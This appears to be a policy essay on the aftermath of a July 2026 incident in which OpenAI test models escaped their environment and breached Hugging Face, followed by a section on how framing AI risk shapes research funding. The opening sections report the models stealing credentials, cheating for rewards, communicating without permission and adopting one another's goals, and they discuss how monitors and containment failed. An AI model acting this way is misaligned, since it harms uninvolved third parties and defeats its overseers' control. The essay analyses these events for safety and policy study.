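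## What followed the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hardly any rules of this kind applied in July 2026, when AI models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Without being told to, the models left the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

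The harm was limited. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported no sign that the intruders had tampered with Hugging Face's public models and datasets. They did take login details and some private data, and OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used four accounts on four other services. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that the same behaviour could have done much more harm in a hospital or a power grid.

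Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the July 2026 incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party entirely on their own. Earlier cases may simply not have been public yet. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". Of the eight conditions for a useful warning shot, it clearly met attribution, because OpenAI named its own models, but it was hardly visceral for anyone outside the industry.

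### Where the money went

By early August, OpenAI's investigation had used 3 million hours on GPUs, the processors that run AI models, partly to have other models read more than 7 billion logs. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, estimated the cost at $4 million to $15 million, probably around $7 million. Some or all of this may have come out of the existing research budget. An OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

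The new monitoring requires extra computing for as long as it runs, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put at about 20 percent in August. A company with a fixed number of chips can then do about 17 percent less work with them (1 − 1/1.2). The records may be useful to researchers, but most of this money pays for watching models rather than for learning why they misbehave, much as the spending on guards at the Swiss wheat trials paid for security rather than research.

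On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The sum was about 14 times the likely cost of OpenAI's investigation. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. According to that article, the whole field needed new defences if the models had escaped on their own, but OpenAI owed an apology rather than a fund if an engineer had set up the test badly.

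OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work, and in August OpenAI published a technical report that partly met the request for details. But OpenAI's summary of its response, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), doesn't mention the $100 million. It is unclear whether Hugging Face received any of it.

On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, to promote AI for cyber defence and develop open-source defensive tools. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that many of the same companies had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government was considering such a ban before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the companies already had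 an interest in defending open-weight models.

The companies that already had a proposal were the first to use the policy window. Hugging Face's experience gave them a good argument for better defensive tools. When Hugging Face began analysing the attack, the safety restrictions on leading commercial models blocked the work, and it had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. Still, better defensive tools would do little to explain why OpenAI's models had carried out the attack.

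Public and philanthropic funding usually moves too slowly to judge after five months. The fiscal 2028 budget request, which the White House is due to send to Congress in early 2027, is the first regular request that American agencies can plan with the incident in mind. Congress can act sooner, as it did with reactor fuel after Fukushima.

### From security to alignment

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven it. The company's actions followed roughly the same order. The steps it announced on 21 July dealt mostly with tighter controls on its systems, a software flaw and help for Hugging Face. By 26 August it had identified four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks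 that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). OpenAI responded by expanding the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also began building exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

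These are alignment questions, so OpenAI's research stayed focused on alignment after the incident. The incident seems to have shifted that research towards similar behaviour, much as Three Mile Island shifted reactor research towards small leaks. OpenAI says it is speeding up existing work and warns that future incidents may look different.

Some of the remedy needed no research, because OpenAI already had safeguards on its public products that it had not applied to these tests. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure during the same test, and the rate fell by a factor of up to 100 or more when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and controls. OpenAI also had monitors that scan a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but they weren't running either.

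OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash had the same weakness.

An OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not see its significance. Similarly, Michelson's analysis of misleading water levels reached the nuclear regulator before the Three Mile Island accident but changed nothing. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

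OpenAI has also turned to the safety case, a method from older industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Thomas's complaint about Uber's framework also applies here, because outsiders need the evidence as well as the list of what a company means to check.

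By November the emphasis was on several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before release, and safeguards afterwards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools and has concluded that isolated test environments alone can't contain highly capable models.

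A change at Anthropic in December is harder to connect to the incident. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models compute their answers internally, had been trying to explain neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey announced a shift towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating its internal activity into text was going well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs. The team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

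If the team keeps its people and computing power, this is redirected research. But the technical reasons would be good even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face. The incident may have made monitoring seem more urgent, especially as Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own models, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

### What outsiders could examine

At first, most of the detail came from Hugging Face, the victim. Its report in late July ran to 23 pages, while OpenAI's update had seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). AI executives had already demanded more detail, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, five weeks after disclosing the incident. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation,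 published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

OpenAI's detailed account was unusually open for a company with so much to lose. Forlini reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to show investors that it had the problem under control. But hacking is a felony when a person does it, and the law is unclear about who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. The account could therefore help someone sue or prosecute the company, the same danger that Meta's lawyers saw in research on teenagers.

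METR and Redwood were also there by invitation. The observer of Facebook's election experiments had called such an arrangement "independence by permission", and it has the same limits here. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that did most of the damage and restricted researchers' access to it. The precaution was sensible, but it makes it hard for anyone else to rerun the model and check OpenAI's explanation.

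The incident led other AI companies to disclose more. Anthropic reviewed its own tests in response and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Meta then disclosed a similar case, and Google confirmed three of its own after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Researchers similarly disclosed 691 adverse events in gene therapy trials after Jesse Gelsinger's death, but the NIH could demand those reports, whereas the AI companies mostly chose what to reveal. Google's confirmation suggests that there may be other cases that companies will disclose only if a reporter asks.

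A few discoveries didn't depend on the companies. Transluce, an AI research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. After a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal on 18 June. The agent reached no personal information, but Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to tell the government.

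### The October dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about the reason. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor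 and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may break a confidentiality rule while doing a job that requires talking to outsiders, and then it matters whether the rule allowed enough contact to do the job. Nobody can judge this without seeing the policy and the messages.

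The dismissals came six weeks after METR's report, too late to prevent it, but they could still make the next investigation worse. An outside evaluator needs employees to explain what the records mean, and employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs over such conversations may say less. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

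### Reporting laws with a high threshold

Several American states had laws on AI incidents before July, but they were written for disasters. Booth explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face incident probably fell below the thresholds of both laws and Illinois's SB 315. No federal law required a report. Even an incident that qualifies under the state laws produces little more than a summary.

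Such a high threshold leaves researchers with almost no data. Suppose AI models break out of their test environments 20 times a year, and one escape in 500 risks harm on that scale. The state would receive one report every 25 years on average, and researchers couldn't use the other 499 escapes to learn what makes escapes more likely. NHTSA's order on automated vehicles is much more useful to researchers because companies must report crashes in which nobody died.

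Booth quotes a post by Alex Bores, the New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores wrote that the version passed by the legislature would have required disclosure of this incident, and that the final version was weaker after lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z. If he is right, OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily in July after helping to remove a requirement to do so.

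Covino and colleagues propose standard reporting rules, with set deadlines and recipients, for models that companies use only internally. They also want companies to produce safety cases for high-stakes uses of AI and, as a backup, to reserve a minimum share of computing power for defensive research. A minimum share could protect alignment research when interest fades, but companies could meet it by relabelling ordinary security work as defensive research.

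State legislatures had little time to respond in 2026. New York's regular session normally ends in June, and California's ended on 31 August, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Changes to either state's reporting law are therefore more likely in 2027.

Company rules can change faster. By mid-August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. But it had started adapting to outside rules before the incident. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

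### Washington before and after July

The US government's strongest known action against an AI company in 2026 came before the incident. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That same month, an executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result was licensing in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

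The US government had already intervened forcefully in June, before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident probably didn't create its willingness to intervene. The government's later statements don't show a steady turn towards regulation either. On 14 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*.

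By early November Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The July incident may have helped prompt the task force, but more recent events could also explain it. Late in the summer and in September, OpenAI disclosed more unexpected behaviour by its agents, including visits to websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns. The task force might coordinate research or only the government's position, so its creation is not yet evidence of support for alignment research. In early November, the government was refusing to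 release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

### What was already under way

OpenAI wrote in August that its new caution was a response to both the incident and the abilities of its coming Astra model. Constantin's headline links the rewriting of the safety rules to the Hugging Face breach, but the article says the rules were rewritten because Astra was approaching a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* likewise attributes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning partly to the growing risks of testing more capable models. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it looked for more evidence of alignment.

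OpenAI had seen similar problems before. The day before it disclosed its role in the incident, the company revealed that it had shut down another internal model after the model got out of its restricted environment. An employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs.

The incident probably caused the joint METR and Redwood investigation and Anthropic's search of its own tests, because each either concerned the incident directly or began in response to it. Its effect on the monitoring and the slower training is less certain, because Astra might have forced OpenAI to adopt much of both within a few months anyway, though perhaps with less computing power and fewer staff moved from other work. No company offers a good comparison, because the other leading developers heard about the incident at the same time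 and were also building more capable models.

Five months is also too short to tell whether the reaction will last. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but they may return to their old work if the next model falls behind schedule. A backlash is lasting by definition, so the reaction to the July incident can't yet count as one.

Three Mile Island shows that early judgments can be misleading. By late August 1979, five months after the accident, support for new reactors was recovering and a House subcommittee had cut the NRC's original budget request. The NRC had not yet told the White House how it was moving its research money. Someone writing then could reasonably have predicted that reactor safety research would gain very little. They would have missed both the new research programme of 1980 and the long decline that began after 1981.

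## How the description of a risk steers the research that follows

OpenAI described the July 2026 incident first as a security problem and then as misaligned behaviour. Both descriptions were accurate, but they call for different experts. A security team closes the hole that the models used, while alignment researchers try to find out why the models looked for one. Social scientists call the choice of description *framing*. It affects research because a funding request has to go to some agency under some heading, and officials there turn to experts they already know, who then propose the kinds of study they know how to do.

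### What people asked about GM crops

European regulators treated GM food mainly as a possible hazard to health and the environment, so much of the research tested for those hazards, including by feeding GM crops to rats. Marris, Wynne and colleagues studied what ordinary people wanted to know in the EU-funded *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). They held 55 focus-group sessions in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, mostly in 1998 and 1999. They recruited groups they expected to disagree, but much the same questions came up everywhere.

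Their report lists twelve of these questions. People asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit and who had decided to develop them. They doubted that regulators could stand up to large companies, and wanted to know who would be accountable for unforeseen harm. A feeding trial could help answer only two of the twelve, which asked whether anyone had seriously assessed the risks and the long-term consequences, and who had done so.

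Most participants knew little about genetics, but their concerns came less from false beliefs about it than from memories of how companies and governments had behaved. Many officials blamed mad cow disease for destroying public trust, whereas participants thought it showed how such institutions normally behave. Participants did not demand zero risk. They assumed that nobody could foresee every effect of a new technology, and they distrusted officials who denied the uncertainty, so a reassuring rat study from those officials was unlikely to change their minds.

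The officials saw the public differently. Some thought people were ignorant and needed educating, while others thought the objections were ethical and appointed ethics advisers. Even the European Commission's call for research on public attitudes, which funded the focus groups, listed one aim as "to improve rationality and balance in the ongoing public dialogue". Marris and colleagues argue that describing the problem this way contributed to it.

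Focus groups can show which arguments people use but not how many people hold them. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which draws on a large survey from November 1999, reports growing opposition to GM food, continued support for medical uses, and an unwillingness to accept risks where people saw no real benefit. That fits the question of why anyone needed the crops. The focus groups suggest that benefit only partly explains why people accepted medical uses more readily than food, because participants also thought medicines were better tested and regulated.

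The feeding trials were still worth doing, because it matters whether a food is poisonous even if nobody asks. But they could not settle a dispute that was largely about power and responsibility. Economists could have studied who gained from the crops, and political scientists could have checked whether regulators enforced their own rules. From 2001 the EU required monitoring after sale, which came closer to what people had asked for. Participants had wanted labels partly so that somebody could trace unexpected harm and withdraw the product.

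### Harrison's advice to AI protesters

In *Go Mobilize*, a history of the GM protests, Charlie Harrison thinks that AI protesters should emphasise injustice, because reasoned arguments about future risks rarely bring people onto the streets. A slogan such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" identifies a danger but not who is causing it, whereas GM protesters could blame Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". Harrison suggests that AI protesters criticise executives who admit the danger and carry on, or the unfairness of a few companies deciding for everyone whether to take the risk.

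This fits the focus groups, where people wanted to know who had decided. But Harrison was looking for ways to win a pause in AI development, and a message that achieves this may not help research. Some GM activists destroyed field trials to make further trials more expensive. Harrison also sees a difficulty for AI protesters in that many AI safety researchers work for the companies they would be attacking, whereas the GM movement had no allies inside Monsanto.

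Harrison acknowledges that the study rests on 70 to 80 hours of research into GM crops and a survey of six historians, but only about ten more hours on social movements. Harrison also discloses having taken part in AI protests. The study's account of the history is therefore more reliable than its advice. Harrison's companion piece on other technologies, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), draws on only two to four hours of research per case.

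### Four descriptions of the danger from AI

Campaigners, officials and researchers describe the danger from AI in at least four ways. The entries in the table are judgments about what research each description tends to lead to.

| Description | Who is likely to take it up | Research it favours | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Alignment teams, specialist funders | Why models pursue goals nobody gave them, and how to detect or contain this | Effects on work and public services |
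| Security | Interior and defence ministries, cyber agencies | Tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or weapons; defences against both | Discrimination, and sometimes publication |
| Present harms, such as job loss or bias | Labour and consumer regulators, social scientists | Audits of systems in use, studies of employment | Behaviour that only more capable models would show |
| Societal resilience | Infrastructure operators, emergency planners | How hospitals, power grids and institutions cope when AI fails or others misuse it | Why the model failed |

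Security research and alignment research overlap. For example, a test of whether a model can break out of a restricted computer system is useful to both a cyber agency and an alignment researcher. But they would probably run different experiments next, because the agency wants a stronger barrier and the researcher wants to change the model's training.

Resilience has recently gained some prominent advocates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call alignment "only one part" of a broad set of defences and resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a method that made the leading companies' models safe would still leave people exposed to models from other developers. They also object to the common views that superintelligence will sweep existing institutions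 aside and that technology must be made to fit those institutions as they are.

The argument for resilience is good, and it doesn't depend on knowing how AI will fail. Accident-tolerant fuel appealed for the same reason after Fukushima. But Kapoor and colleagues made the argument while announcing STABL, a new research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have some interest in calling the subject neglected. STABL will also study whether AI can automate AI research, a question that matters to people worried about loss of control.

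In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience programme for critical infrastructure in the United States, where they think adoption of AI is outrunning the ability to guard against its risks. The programme would probably pay different people from those who do alignment research, because much of the work would suit engineers who understand power or water systems. An alignment researcher may have good reasons to support it, but should not expect it to fund alignment research.

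### What changed when two institutes changed their names

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, so researchers can compare the new descriptions with the work that followed.

Britain was the first country to drop "safety" from its institute's name, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists. It said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", but also quoted Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change".

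Critics doubted this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now, an American research group, thought the government was turning towards using AI in defence and national security. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that bias had never been the team's main focus and that other programmes in his department dealt with it. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both.

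Alignment research did well under the institute's new name. The institute announced its Alignment Project in the summer of 2025. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute had described the subject in terms of security, but an alignment researcher could have written the same questions without that word. AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

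Research on AI's wider effects received less money. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, describes grants for studying what happens when AI becomes part of systems such as healthcare and energy. The alignment fund was nearly seven times as large, although part of its money came from companies. Alignment, the research most closely associated with the word "safety", was therefore still well funded after the institute dropped that word from its name. The new name may not have brought in the money, since the institute might have raised it anyway.

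In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reported Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he gave the centre a largely national-security agenda. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign AI systems.

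The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the new name. A tester can show today that a model helps someone write malicious code, but showing that a future model would resist being shut down is much harder. An agency that insists on demonstrable risks will therefore tend to leave research on shutdown resistance to others.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. At first the evidence favoured MacKenzie, because the centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and would keep testing models with companies (NIST, 2025). In June 2026 a House committee also advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal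 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

By November 2026 the centre looked much weaker. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office as well. In August, Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) had already described many details of the government's wider testing framework as confidential. Treating AI as a security matter makes secrecy easier to justify, but the British institute has "security" in its name and still funds outside researchers in eight countries.

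In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A State Department cable applied the change to emails, speeches and job titles but not to legal language, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Some agencies were still using "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

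Superintelligence is what many alignment campaigners fear most, but Trump chose the word because he liked it better than "artificial". There is no sign that the new name brought alignment research any money, and it didn't cause the centre's loss of independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months before October, well before the order. A new name seems to have little effect on research unless it comes with a new remit, new money or a new boss.

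### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of describing AI as an extinction risk think it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would not vary with the topic.

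Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all were false, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance, so the last column uses a stricter test that allows for this.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Significant after adjustment? |
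|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. It might have been a real effect, but it didn't reappear in the larger third study. In that study, people in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about bias or job losses.

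The result is weaker evidence about research funding, because a reader can worry about two dangers at once, while an agency with a fixed budget has to divide its money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would mean following budgets over several years.

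Critics also claim that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful and attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. This seems at least as likely, although some executives may still find the talk useful.

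### What the polls can and can't tell campaigners

Polls from around 2023 show wide concern about AI but little urgency. *Go Mobilize* reports that about 45 percent of Americans thought AI could cause human extinction, and more than half supported a pause on some kinds of development. Yet fewer than 0.5 percent named AI as the most important political issue. This doesn't necessarily mean the public is indifferent, since equally few named Medicare or Social Security, which are politically dangerous to cut.

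The wording of a poll question can greatly change the answer. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, half of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In other surveys, people ranked AI well below nuclear war and climate change, and only slightly above asteroids. Support for a pause was steadier across several wordings in an April 2023 YouGov poll. All these polls predate the July 2026 incident by at least three years, so they show the effect of wording better than they show current opinion.

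Majority support for pausing AI development also doesn't imply majority support for alignment research. Someone who wants development to stop may see no reason to fund experiments on advanced models, much as Europeans who opposed GM crops had little reason to want more field trials.

### Broad coalitions

Concern about AI is spread across groups that want different things, so campaigners disagree about whether to unite them. Those in favour point out that the same few companies are behind many of the harms, and that a pause would reduce both present and future ones. The GM protests brought together environmentalists, consumer groups, farmers and religious groups. They also had allies in government, including Green parties. Harrison thinks AI protesters lacked such allies in 2023.

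Harrison's preferred allies are artists. Writers and actors had gone on strike partly over AI, and artists had filed copyright lawsuits that could make it harder to train large models. An alliance would give campaigners more supporters and more public sympathy. But if the artists won, companies would mainly have to pay for the works in their training data or remove them, and neither would help anyone understand why a model deceives its users.

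Groups that campaign against biased algorithms are harder to ally with a movement for pausing the most advanced AI models. The Algorithmic Justice League has called concern about existential risk "corporate-funded junk science". Other possible allies want rules on facial recognition or autonomous weapons, which a pause would not deliver. Harrison doubts that a "Big Tent" of squabbling people would help, and that seems right for a street movement that needs one demand.

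The renamings also show how a party label might hurt a field of research. Lutnick associated the old institute with censorship, and Kyle deliberately distanced the British one from arguments about bias and free speech. Kyle belonged to a Labour government, so the reaction was not only conservative. If alignment researchers had tied their case closely to work on discrimination, they might have found it harder to get £27 million from an institute that had just disowned the subject. But researchers who study discrimination could fairly complain that keeping this distance leaves them isolated.

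A narrower alliance may avoid some of this. Trade unions, civil rights groups and alignment researchers would all benefit if companies had to report incidents and let outsiders examine the records, and they could support such a rule without agreeing on which danger is worst. It would also be harder for one party to claim the alliance as its own if the groups came from both political sides.

### Before an incident and just after one

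Before an incident, advocates have time to get several descriptions of a risk accepted. Officials have no particular failure to explain, so they can fund work on loss of control as part of security without deciding which of the two was to blame, roughly as Britain did. The period before an incident is also the best time to take up questions like those from the focus groups, such as who will be responsible if something goes wrong, because any answer given after an accident will look like an excuse.

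A description of an incident has to fit what happened, and just afterward often nobody knows what did. On 13 November 2026 an apparent telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States. When a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be involved, he corrected the term to "SI" and said he could not rule anything out (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). An advocate who blamed AI that afternoon would have been guessing, and if the cause had turned out to be a damaged cable, critics could easily have quoted the mistake for years.

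Waiting for certainty also has a drawback, because the first explanation people accept tends to determine the remedy. If investigators had blamed the Tempe crash only on the driver's phone use, their findings would have justified a camera pointed at the driver but no changes to the software. After the July 2026 incident, companies were offering new cyber defences a month before OpenAI published its full account of the cause.

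Advocates can request records and access first, because these are useful whatever caused the incident. They can also say in advance what evidence would point to misalignment rather than a stolen password or a badly configured server, and which study each finding would justify. If the cause was a stolen password, the money should go to security.
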